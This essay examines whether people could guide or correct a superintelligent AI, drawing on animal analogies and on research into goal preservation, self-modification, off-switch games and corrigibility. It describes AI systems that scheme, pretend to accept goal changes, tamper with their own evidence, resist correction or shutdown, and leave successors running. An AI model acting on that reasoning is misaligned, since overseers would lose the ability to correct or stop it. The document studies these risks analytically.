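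The examples of the fungus and the Council show a trade-off. Under the first arrangement, the ants can recognise everything the humans do for them, but they lose their colonies as a result. Under the second, they may get far more help, but the Council, not the ants, does the guiding. If the weaker party can veto whatever it cannot understand, the stronger party can do little more than what the weaker one could have thought of itself.

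However, the ants never get to revise an arrangement. Conitzer assumes that someone fixed the rules before each memoir began, and the humans carry them out. People in the ants' position could allow the mysterious drug in one colony first, and allow it elsewhere only if that colony survived. They could do this without knowing what a fungus is, as long as they understood what a trial is and had some way of telling the humans to continue or stop. People, unlike ants, have both. Trials would not catch every problem, since some harms appear late or everywhere at once, and the anteater farms would have passed any trial that only counted dead anteaters. But trials would let people guide some changes they did not understand.

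Conitzer also concedes that some of these outcomes may not be so bad. People who like the Earth roughly as it is might accept life on a sacred Ant Hill, as long as they admitted that they were giving up most of what the universe has to offer. They would have to be sure, because they could not reverse the choice later.

### Where people differ from dogs

People would probably depend on a superintelligent AI much as a dog depends on its human. Most people already rely on power grids and payment systems that they couldn't repair, though other people can. If AIs were the only ones able to run such systems, people would be in Jasper's position, and refusing a change to the AI might mean losing something they couldn't do without.

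Humans would be guiding an AI they had made, but dogs did not make their owners. If anything, people made dogs. In the satirical *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans*, Treder (2009) suggests that worried researchers should forget about designing a friendly AI and make Fido superintelligent instead, because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs for loyalty and obedience.

*Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* compared dogs and wolves that had grown up with people and lived under similar conditions. When a familiar person led the way from one tray to another, the dogs followed in 70% of trials and the wolves in 42%. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the true difference may be smaller. Dogs and wolves cooperated with people equally successfully, so breeding seems to have affected who takes the lead more than whether the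 animals can work with people.

In that history, the more intelligent party shaped the less intelligent one. With AI, it would be the other way around, at least to begin with. An article in Scientific American puts the AI in the dog's place, comparing its training to teaching a dog to sit with praise and treats. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* argues that earlier animals could have prevented factory farming if they had kept humans from becoming so intelligent or made sure that humans valued animal welfare. Animals can no longer do this because humans are too powerful, but people can still act before a superintelligence exists.

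Conitzer concedes that AI is "of our own creation" but says that this does not matter for his purposes. He is right, since he asks what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. But it matters a great deal to whether people can guide a superintelligence, because they choose its training and can reject a version they dislike. Still, a breeder's work lasts because dogs cannot undo it, and Treder's joke leaves out that Fido might change his own loyalty once he could redesign his brain.

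People also have language. Treder reports that an average dog knows about 165 words and the cleverest about 250, according to research by the psychologist Stanley Coren. An owner can use those words to call the dog or name a toy, but the dog can't use them to ask questions. A person who doesn't understand a proposal can ask for a definition, an example or the case against it, and can repeat the question later to see whether the answer has changed. But an AI might also use language to persuade her to withdraw a sensible objection, which an owner can't do with a dog.

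Finally, a dog can't get a second human to check on the first, but people could ask one AI to examine another's proposals or to research how to keep later AIs aligned. Conitzer thinks some help of this kind is sensible, but he considers fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that did it would be people's last piece of alignment work. A checking AI extends human guidance only as far as people can guide the checker, though that may still be useful. People who couldn't follow a superintelligence's redesign of itself might be able to direct a less capable AI that could follow part of it, but whether they could guide that AI would come into question again as it improved.

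Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* disputes that one can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between machines and humans. This is a good objection to Shannon's version, which in effect gives a ratio between minds without specifying what is measured. Dogs are hard to place on a single scale, since they can follow a scent that no person can detect. But Conitzer's version requires only one kind of important decision that an AI can think about and people cannot, so it doesn't need a scale. An AI could face such decisions even if it were worse than people at many other things.

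### Could people follow any explanation, given time?

The remaining point of comparison is the gap in concepts, where the disagreement is more about humans than about AI. Some people think human understanding is universal, meaning that humans can understand anything any mind can, given enough time and patient explanation.

There are good reasons to hold this view. Ordinary schoolchildren, with much the same brains as people in antiquity, learn mathematics that the best ancient thinkers did not have. People write down what they learn, build on it and divide subjects among specialists. A dog that lived for a thousand years would presumably still not know what a country is. If people are universal in this sense and dogs are not, the comparison fails at its central point, and a superintelligence would differ from people mainly in speed.

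Conitzer is not convinced, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, even a century after it was developed. Physicists can predict the results of experiments, but he thinks seeing what a theory makes possible may take more than prediction. He imagines an alien with a poor feel for ordinary mechanics that could predict the result of any experiment with balls and ramps but never think of the wheel.

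Engineers have used quantum physics to build lasers and transistors, so people's poor intuition for the theory did not prevent them from finding some of its possibilities. But Conitzer worries about the possibilities that people have missed, and nobody can list those. He acknowledges this difficulty in the chapter on ants, where he explains that he needs an analogy because humans cannot give examples of options they could never have dreamed of. This makes his claim hard to refute, but it also means that nobody can support it with a clear example.

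"Following an explanation" can mean carrying out each step or understanding why the steps lead to the result. With enough paper, a person could do all the arithmetic by which a language model picks its next word and arrive at the same word, but she would have no idea why the model picked it. Universality in the first, weaker sense is plausible, but it is useless for guidance, because an overseer needs to understand a proposal well enough to judge whether it is good.

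She may not need to understand all of it, though. *What Success Might Look Like* describes Alice, who runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, works far beyond her comprehension. Her assistant, Bob, is a copy of SuperMind. Overnight, Bob turns the company's research into models and demonstrations that Alice can use to make decisions, and he tests them on another human, Charlie, before she gets up. Alice never grasps the details, but Bob can bring her a little closer to understanding them each day.

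The essay compares Alice to a consumer who could not build any of the products she uses but notices when they don't work. It also mentions a comedy sketch in which clients demand that an expert draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The clients get nowhere because they insist on a method they don't understand. They should have talked about what they wanted the drawing for. Alice avoids their mistake by asking how SuperMind's work will affect the things she knows and cares about.

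The dog comparison leaves out Bob's teaching. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at explaining things than any human teacher. No owner has ever been able to explain Turkey to a dog, but this may be as much because dogs lack language as because the owner is so much cleverer. But the essay assumes that people have already solved the technical and political problems, so Bob is honest and wants human feedback. It admits that Charlie could not catch an AI that set out to deceive him.

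In a sense, a dog can also do what Alice does. It can tell whether it is hot, hungry or alone, and it can judge a move to Turkey by those standards once it gets there. Alice has more standards and can acquire new ones. If Bob tells her that a redesign of SuperMind would make it less willing to report its own mistakes, she can decide that this matters and ask about it every morning from then on. She depends on Bob to tell her, but she can understand what he tells her. At Conitzer's third level, some of what mattered most to her could not be explained in any terms she could learn. The main difference between the two pictures is whether such things exist, and neither author can settle that.

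Even if people are universal, meaning they can eventually understand everything, they might understand too late to be useful unless the AI waits for them. Waiting would make sense because they would understand in the end, whereas a dog would never form a view on a country such as Turkey, however long a human waited.

Conitzer describes an intermediate possibility, in which AI comes to understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as well as people could after a few generations of work. People would be clearly inferior to it, but with a lot of effort and help they could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that AI would stop there, because human beings appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be close to the highest possible level of understanding. The case still deserves more attention than he gives it, because an AI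 might pass through this stage on the way to a higher one, and what people asked of it then could matter a great deal.

### Mothers, employers and guide dogs

Some writers compare humans and AI to pairs in which the less capable party does better than a dog or an ant. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argued that people should stop trying to dominate AI and give it something like a maternal instinct. Hinton said a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

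A baby influences its mother because she cares about it. When it cries, she gets up because she minds whether it is hungry, and the baby doesn't have to understand anything or win an argument. A baby can change its mother's career far more than a dog can change its owner's, but it doesn't choose the new career and can't stop her from taking it for an injection. Care makes the stronger party pay attention to feedback and act on it kindly, but the stronger party still decides what the feedback means. Babies also grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people would not catch up with a superintelligence in this way, and the capability gap might keep widening.

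Hinton expects that most superintelligent AI mothers would not want to remove the maternal instinct from themselves, because they would not want people to die. His argument relies on goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to keep its present goals because it judges changes by those goals. This is a reasonable hope if developers get the instinct right, but an AI with a slightly wrong version would have the same reason to keep that version. Nobody knows how to instil such an instinct reliably. A few months earlier, Hinton had compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill its owner once it had grown up.

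In Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the weaker party is an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company. The child has no trusted adult to turn to and must hire a chief executive to run the company and make the decisions a parent would make. Some applicants are saints, who really want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes. The child can't see references and has to rely on interviews and work trials.

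Cotra considers the tests an eight-year-old might use to choose an adult to run a company. The child could ask for each candidate's plans and pick the most convincing, but can't tell which plans are good. If the child chose the adult whose decisions most resembled the child's own, the company would be run with an eight-year-old's judgement. A trial period would favour whoever made the child happiest or seemed to put the most money in the bank. A sycophant would do these things eagerly, and a schemer would do them until the job was secure. The child represents a person training an AI, and the hiring process represents the training, which selects a model by its outward behaviour.

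The child's power comes from a contract. The child owns the company and can decide whom to employ and on what terms. This is more power than a dog has, and the child also understands roughly what a company is. But the child may notice a bad choice only as a penniless adult. The contract also works only as long as someone can enforce it, and courts might be unable to enforce one against a superintelligence.

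Developers have some advantages over the child. They can watch a model at every earlier stage of its training and interview copies of the same candidate in a thousand different ways. They can also ask the candidates to check one another, though Cotra describes a disagreement about whether this would work. Optimists expect that developers could reward models for reporting one another's misconduct, so that even sycophants would help expose schemers. Pessimists expect most models to be schemers, which would not care about the reward and would have more to gain from cooperating with each other once they were collectively stronger than people. The child's problem is mainly one of honesty, because one reliable saint could explain a great deal. Conitzer's dog already has an honest owner, so finding one would not help it.

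A guide dog leads a blind person through traffic, but it does not choose where they are going. Hadley's *The Truth About Guide Dogs* calls it a myth that the dog will know the destination, and explains that the person decides the route. According to BC & Alberta Guide Dogs' *Guide Dogs & Navigation*, the dog walks in a straight line and stops at kerbs, and the handler directs every turn. The dog can also refuse an order. At a crossing, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it seems safe, but the dog stays where it is if a car is coming. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* calls this intelligent disobedience, and the school trains its dogs to disobey any command that would put the handler in danger.

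The dog has this influence because it has a skill that the handler lacks. People could have similar influence over a superintelligence only if they had something it lacked. In the chapter on ants, Conitzer considers an AI that is intellectually far superior to people but has no access to what it is like to be one, much as a scientist who has always lived in black-and-white surroundings might know everything about colour except what red looks like. People could then tell the AI something it could not find out for itself, and it would have good reason to listen. But a guide dog only vetoes steps while the handler chooses the destination, so if people had only the dog's role, the AI would choose the goals.

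People who want to guide a superintelligence would rather be the blind handler. She cannot see the traffic, but she decides where to go and knows when she has arrived, while the dog deals with obstacles she may never learn about. This arrangement is encouraging because it works every day even though she cannot check what the dog perceives. It works partly because sighted people spent years training and testing the dog before she relied on it. Nobody could train and test a superintelligence at Conitzer's third level in this way, because nobody could see what it saw.

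### Feedback and willingness

The dog comparison supports the claim that if an AI makes decisions using concepts people cannot acquire, they will be able to tell it little that it can use in those decisions, and they will not be able to judge the changes it proposes to itself. The comparison gives no reason to think that an AI would make all, or even any, of its decisions this way. It also leaves people the options that Conitzer's ants lacked, such as running a trial or refusing to go on.

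The comparison does not show that the AI would refuse human feedback. In Conitzer's examples, the owner wants to know what her dog thinks, and the humans serve the ants faithfully to the end. Real owners differ greatly in how much they will give up for a dog. One turns down a job abroad because the dog is too old to fly, while another takes the job and leaves the dog at a shelter. The two dogs understand equally little about the decision, so the difference must lie in what their owners want.

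## An agent that can rewrite its own goals

People's goals may change over the years without their choosing it. An AI that could restructure its own mind could also change its goals on purpose. Many writers on AI argue that it would have no reason to discard good goals, in reply to the worry that giving it such goals is pointless if it can change them later.

*Preference stability* gives the standard example. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that it would lead him to commit murders, which he regards as bad. He might be content after taking it, but he makes the decision by the values he has beforehand. By the same logic, an AI that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips would refuse to stop wanting paperclips.

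Hinton relied on this goal preservation when he expected AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct. Omohundro expects it in almost any sufficiently advanced AI. He describes an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. An agent that replaced its utility function would pursue something else, and would usually get less of what it values now.

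### The price of refusing

Suppose an agent values only A, which could be paperclips or lives saved. It expects 100 units of A if it keeps its present goal and 10 if it changes, because its changed self would still produce a little A by accident. It might be able to satisfy the new goal completely, but that doesn't count, since it compares the two futures by A alone. If refusing the change costs it c units of A, it refuses as long as

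100 − c > 10

So it refuses unless refusing costs it more than 90 units (at exactly 90, it has no preference).

erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, and imagines that only he can kill a researcher who is about to complete a hostile AI. If that AI would kill everyone, refusing costs far more lives than Gandhi would ever take, so his present goal favours the pill. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives less dramatic cases. A system that had become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed.

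Developers could try to use this by threatening to switch the agent off if it refuses. Suppose they carry out the threat with probability p, and the agent then produces no A. Refusing is now worth 100(1 − p), so the agent prefers accepting to refusing once p is above 0.9. But it could also pretend to accept. If the developers detect the pretence and switch it off with probability q, pretending is worth 100(1 − q), which is better than accepting unless q is above 0.9. The threat works only if people can check whether the goal really changed, and at present they mostly infer a model's goals from its behaviour.

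Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will preserve their goals. An agent could have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting its stored utility function to have the value zero, though nobody is likely to build such an agent. An agent whose utility function took up a lot of memory might delete parts it never expected to use. In the third case, which he finds more interesting, an agent that fears attack might give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would set back its other goals, and show the change to its enemies to deter them. An AI might therefore change its goals because of its rivals, regardless of what its developers intended.

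People don't preserve their goals very strictly. They go to university, emigrate and have children, knowing this may change what they care about. A woman might expect motherhood to make her less ambitious and still want a child. She has no single goal that would make her reject the change, and some of her wishes may be about the kind of person she becomes. The argument that an agent will preserve its goals applies most clearly to an agent with one settled goal about the outside world, and nobody has found such a goal in the weights of a trained model. Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems would work out their goals and write them down, so that later versions would know what to serve. That is plausible, but the AI would be interpreting its own tendencies, and it might not arrive at the goals its developers had in mind.

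### Three ways to judge a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each time step in their model, the agent acts and may also choose its utility function for the next step. It then receives an observation. The utility function assigns each step a number between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ, less than 1, once for every step of delay. The total discounted utility it can expect is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

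Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates Q, the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

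- Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have after the action. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated the same way. The agent calculates V either for π, its current policy (its rule for choosing actions), or for πₜ₊₁, the policy it will have after changing itself.

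Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. With γ at 0.9, suppose honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step, for a discounted total of 5, while an agent that no longer cared about winning would play carelessly and earn 0.05 a step, for a total of 0.5.

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It expects 5 from honest play and 10 from the command, so it types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing its utility function in this way is always optimal for such an agent. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its false score, and people could find it hard to stop. It might instead become indifferent to being switched off.

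The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It expects 5 whether or not it types the command, so it may type it by accident and end up with 0.5. It could also damage its own circuits without realising that this would affect its later decisions.

The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its changed self would act. It compares 5 with 0.5 and leaves the command alone, much as Gandhi refuses the pill.

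Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the agent considers a new version of itself that would act worse, by the original utility function, after just one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, it values the new version slightly less than the present one. It always takes the most valuable action, so it will not choose the new version, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that an agent of this general kind could behave optimally and leave itself unmodified. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers all optimal realistic agents, including those that break ties arbitrarily. These agents may still modify themselves harmlessly, for example by making their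 code faster.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they define such agents as maximising the original utility. The theorem is useful mainly for its conditions. The agent must be a perfect maximiser and must know which actions would change it, and how. Its utility function must neither reward nor punish self-modification itself, and its observations must not depend on how it has modified itself. The theorem assumes the agent can make any change at any time, so it also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

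Even under these conditions, the theorem does not rule out the possibility that the chess agent could tamper with the program that runs the board to make it report wins that never happened. The agent's goal would be unchanged, but the evidence it received would be false.

A language model does not explicitly contain any of the three formulas. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise reward at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have the hedonistic agent's incentive to change themselves. But training a model with rewards does not guarantee that it will care about the rewards, so it is unclear which of the three agents a much more capable model would resemble. It might resemble different ones in different situations.

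### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent is a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption and consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by a small amount, ε (epsilon). This is the most that its whole future, discounted as before, may lose by its choices. They find that if such an agent can modify itself, the expected loss over its remaining future, counted from step t, may be as large as

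min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term comes from discounting. At the start, the agent weights a loss at step t by only γᵗ⁻¹, so it can accept a change that will do great damage much later and still be within ε of the best choice. The second term is the most the agent can lose.

With γ at 0.9, the most the agent could achieve is 10. If ε is 0.1, its choices at the start lose at most 1% of that maximum. The possible loss grows to nearly 0.3 after ten steps and reaches the full 10 by the forty-fifth. Tětek and colleagues construct agents that lose at least γ times this possible loss, which is nine-tenths of it here. A comparable agent that could not modify itself would never lose more than ε.

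A person who hardly cares about the distant future could make a similar mistake by signing a contract that will ruin him in thirty years in return for a trivial convenience today. He might consider this a very small error. The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the faster it can deteriorate.

Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause a limited loss. Suppose the agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at each step. Its loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With an error of 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best by its almost correct standards, so it never adopts a change that looks worse by them.

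This seems to be good news for developers who get an AI's goals nearly right, but only if the agent's utility function is close to the correct one in every possible situation, including those nobody has tested. Two goals that agree throughout training but differ wildly afterwards do not meet this condition.

Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. The deterioration is a problem only if people care more about the future than the agent's discounting implies, since the agent loses at most ε when the future is discounted at its rate. This mismatch arises when developers build in discounting for convenience, perhaps because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

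Pu and colleagues report that even harmless further training, or the experience an agent accumulates, can unintentionally weaken the safety of present models. This doesn't confirm the exponential formula, but it is a reason not to assume that a self-modifying AI will keep its goals merely because doing so would be rational.

### Keeping good goals and defending bad ones

The theorem about realistic agents applies whether or not the goal is good. If developers gave such an agent the right goal, it would protect that goal through all its later changes, even after it became far more capable than them. But if they made a mistake in the goal and later tried to fix it, the agent would resist, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

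Omohundro gives the example of someone trying to change the chess robot's utility function so that it also values playing checkers. The change is reasonable, but the robot resists because it would play less chess afterwards. In the earlier example, a correction that reduced the expected amount of A from 100 units to 60 would still leave the agent most of what it wanted, but the agent would have reason to sacrifice up to 40 units to prevent the correction.

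Letting the AI learn its values gradually may not avoid this. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that most values would lead an agent to prevent any further change to them. He considers the problem worse for an AI that learns on the job, because its current values affect what it does and so what it learns next.

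A household robot might learn that its owners like a tidy desk before it learns that they want to keep their letters. By its current values, learning about the letters would only lead to more clutter, so it might avoid the lesson by tidying up while they are out, or by asking only whether they like a clean desk. It could do this without any hostility, and its owners might not notice until they looked for a letter.

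Before an AI can prevent people from correcting it, they need to either get its goal right or build it to accept correction. Some researchers are trying to design AI that accepts correction. In experiments since 2024, some models have acted to keep training from changing their values.

### Would an AI repair its own faults?

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues, roughly, that an AI intelligent enough to defend a bad goal would also be intelligent enough to see that the goal was bad. The title refers to a scenario in which an AI programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks an AI could do this only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

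But a superintelligent AI would know that it was fallible. Its more abstract concepts would be vague, some of its probabilities would be wrong, and it would often have to stop a search before finishing. Suppose the programmers told it that the drip plan resulted from such an error. According to Loosemore, the scenario only works if the AI replies that it doesn't care, which contradicts what it knows about itself. He expects the AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human minds do. It would also protect the code that checks its plans against the programmers' intentions. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says more cautiously that the AI would become "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

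Loosemore conflates mistakes about how to achieve a goal with mistakes in the goal itself. An AI that knows it is fallible has a reason to check whether the drip would produce the most pleasure, as its utility function measures pleasure, but that doesn't give it a reason to want something else. It could agree with the programmers about what they had meant to build and still pursue the goal they actually gave it, without contradicting itself. Similarly, Gandhi would still refuse the pill if he discovered that his parents had hoped to raise a ruthless soldier.

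Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI would fix only what it considers flaws. An AI that does not care about human welfare probably has no wish to start caring about it. They give the example of a serial killer, whom greater intelligence and discipline would probably make more dangerous, not kinder. They accept that some people grow kinder as they reflect, but they think this happens because those people already have kind impulses that compete with spiteful ones. An AI might instead have to settle a conflict between two drives that no human has, and it would do so using other drives that were just as strange.

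They also consider the idea of tricking an AI into improving itself, by making it believe that it wants a wonderful future when its real drives aim at something else. They doubt this would work, since an AI able to rebuild itself around humane goals could probably tell that someone was fooling it.

Their prediction that reflection might undo an AI's humane goals is compatible with goal preservation, because the two concern different stages. An agent has good reason to preserve a goal once that goal is clear. If it has many conflicting drives, it must first decide which of them to treat as its goals, and until then it is hard to say what it would preserve. The good tendencies that developers had trained into a model might therefore lose out when it sorted through its drives, and the model might then resist the developers' attempts to change the result.

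Loosemore has a better case when the AI's goal refers to people's intentions. He discusses Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI meant to satisfy its programmers rewires their brains to make them approve of its plans. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. If asking first were one of the AI's goals, breaking that rule would be a flaw by its own standards, and it would have reason to repair any part of itself that tended to break the rule. But this assumes the developers have already given it the right goal, which is the difficult part.

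He was also right that AI need not consist of rigid logic. Language models respond to context and have no explicit list of axioms, so they are closer to the design he favoured than to the one he attacked. Yet they still cheat on tasks and disobey instructions, so this flexibility has not been enough to make them safe.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a fault survived repeated self-improvement. In a system called Hyperagents, one agent rewrites another agent and also its own procedure for making improvements. Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno added tasks to the system's benchmark that led it to write a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The system evidently had no standard by which the insecure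 code counted as something to fix. It was not defending the instruction, and it is not a superintelligence.

### Would an AI fear its successor?

An AI that wants to preserve its goals might also be reluctant to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that created it for the same reasons it would threaten people. The creator could not be sure that its successor would share its goals, and might be unable to stop a successor that didn't.

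In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The original realises its mistake when the new AI starts taking apart the original's hardware. Giving the successor the same goal might not help. If the original gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that rule will get credit only for its own, and the two will compete for materials. The original could instead make both AIs serve a single shared goal, or modify its own code without building a separate AI. Salib argues that it would still face much the same difficulties as human developers.

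Whether an AI would choose to improve itself would depend on the order in which it acquired three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that an improved version kept its goals. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger might do so recklessly. Salib thinks this order is unlikely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger, while even people find it hard to align an AI. He therefore predicts that progress would stop for a time near the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might push AIs to continue anyway, but he cites work in game theory suggesting that they could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

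The argument holds only if the risk outweighs the gain, which it may not. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of A if it stays as it is, 1,000 if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and none if the successor has a different goal. Building a successor is the better choice if the chance of success is above one in ten. If the agent also saw an even chance that its developers would soon replace it with an AI that did not value A, staying as it is would be worth only 50 units, and the chance of success would only have to be above one in twenty. An agent with a lot to lose and little to gain would be more cautious.

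The barrier may also be lower for an AI with simple goals. A wish for more paperclips is easier to write down, and to check for in a successor, than a concern for everything that matters to people. An AI with humane values might hesitate to build a successor while one that cared only about paperclips went ahead, the opposite of what people would want. The difference would be smaller if both AIs had to train their successors as developers do now, because even a simple goal is hard to instil by training and hard to find in the weights. An AI that could prove things about its successor's goals would face less risk. Either AI could probably run on faster chips or use better tools without much risk to its goals, though copying itself many times could create rivals.

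Salib concedes that people could build a superintelligence without help from AI, and companies have strong commercial reasons to try. AI systems already do much of the work on their successors, but this is weak evidence against his prediction, because developers train them to do it and people still direct the research. If an AI did come to fear its successor, it could stop the work only by defying the people who ordered it, so its caution about self-improvement would give it another reason to resist human direction.

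## An agent that lets humans correct it or switch it off

An agent usually resists correction because a corrected version of itself would achieve less of what it wants now. Researchers in Berkeley asked whether an agent would still resist if it wanted only what is best for a particular person and was unsure what that was. Such an agent might learn more about what is best for that person from an attempt to switch it off.

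### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and is considering an action that could be good or bad for the human. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

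The robot values the outcome exactly as the human does. If she always knows what is good for her, she will stop the action only when it is bad for her, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and also that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Her decision gives the robot information because it depends on her interests. A lightning strike that switched the robot off would give it no such information, so it would have good reason to protect itself from lightning.

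Real people make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +40 if it is good and −60 if it is bad, and the human errs at rate e in either direction, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, its options are worth:

- Acting: 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30
- Waiting: 0.9 × (1 − e) × 40 − 0.1 × e × 60 = 36 − 42e

The agent defers to a person only while e, the person's error rate, is below about 14%. It would defer to someone who is wrong one time in ten, but not one time in five.

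If the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure, acting is worth 39 and waiting is worth 39.6 − 40.2e, so it waits only if the person's error rate e is below about 1.5%. It no longer asks the person who is wrong one time in ten, even though her judgment is as good as before. If the robot were only 60% sure, acting would be worth zero on average, the same as switching itself off, and it would wait for anyone who is right more than half the time.

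Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

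This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to guide a superintelligence, because an AI that defers out of uncertainty will defer less as it comes to know more than the human. People can lose out by stopping an AI that really does know better, but they would have to take its word that its 99% confidence was justified, and they would most want an off switch when it was not.

Developers can't solve this by keeping the AI permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn what the human wanted in some other way might disable the switch before finding out, and then decide what to do.

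### An error the AI does not suspect

Uncertainty helps only if the AI is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer may make a mistake. An AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. A correctly programmed AI would listen to her. But in one case in ten, a sign error makes the AI believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the AI sees no reason to listen to her.

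The faulty AI is still uncertain, but the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so nothing she says can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, so she loses 2.5 on average. She can never gain more than 2, so she would do better not to use the AI. An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because her order to shut down gives the faulty AI no reason to stop.

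Carey then considers an AI that programmers have hard-wired to shut down on command, whatever it believes. This works, and the human can expect to gain 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situations in which it would receive the command, the faulty version avoids them and the loss returns.

Carey therefore argues for a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for people to verify, and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The AI should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thought such a system was feasible but did not design one. His objection is stronger for language models, since they contain no explicit list of possible human values that a programmer could check for a sign error.

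### What corrigibility requires

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked for an agent that would accept correction even if its makers had given it the wrong goal. A corrigible agent would accept correction, and preferably help with it, without manipulating anyone. It would also repair a broken safety measure or at least report it.

They studied a simplified case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements for its utility function:

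1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

For an AI that can restructure itself, the most important requirement is the one about successors. An agent could shut down promptly when asked but leave a successor running that ignores the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, account for this by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which happens only when the agent and all its subagents have stopped.

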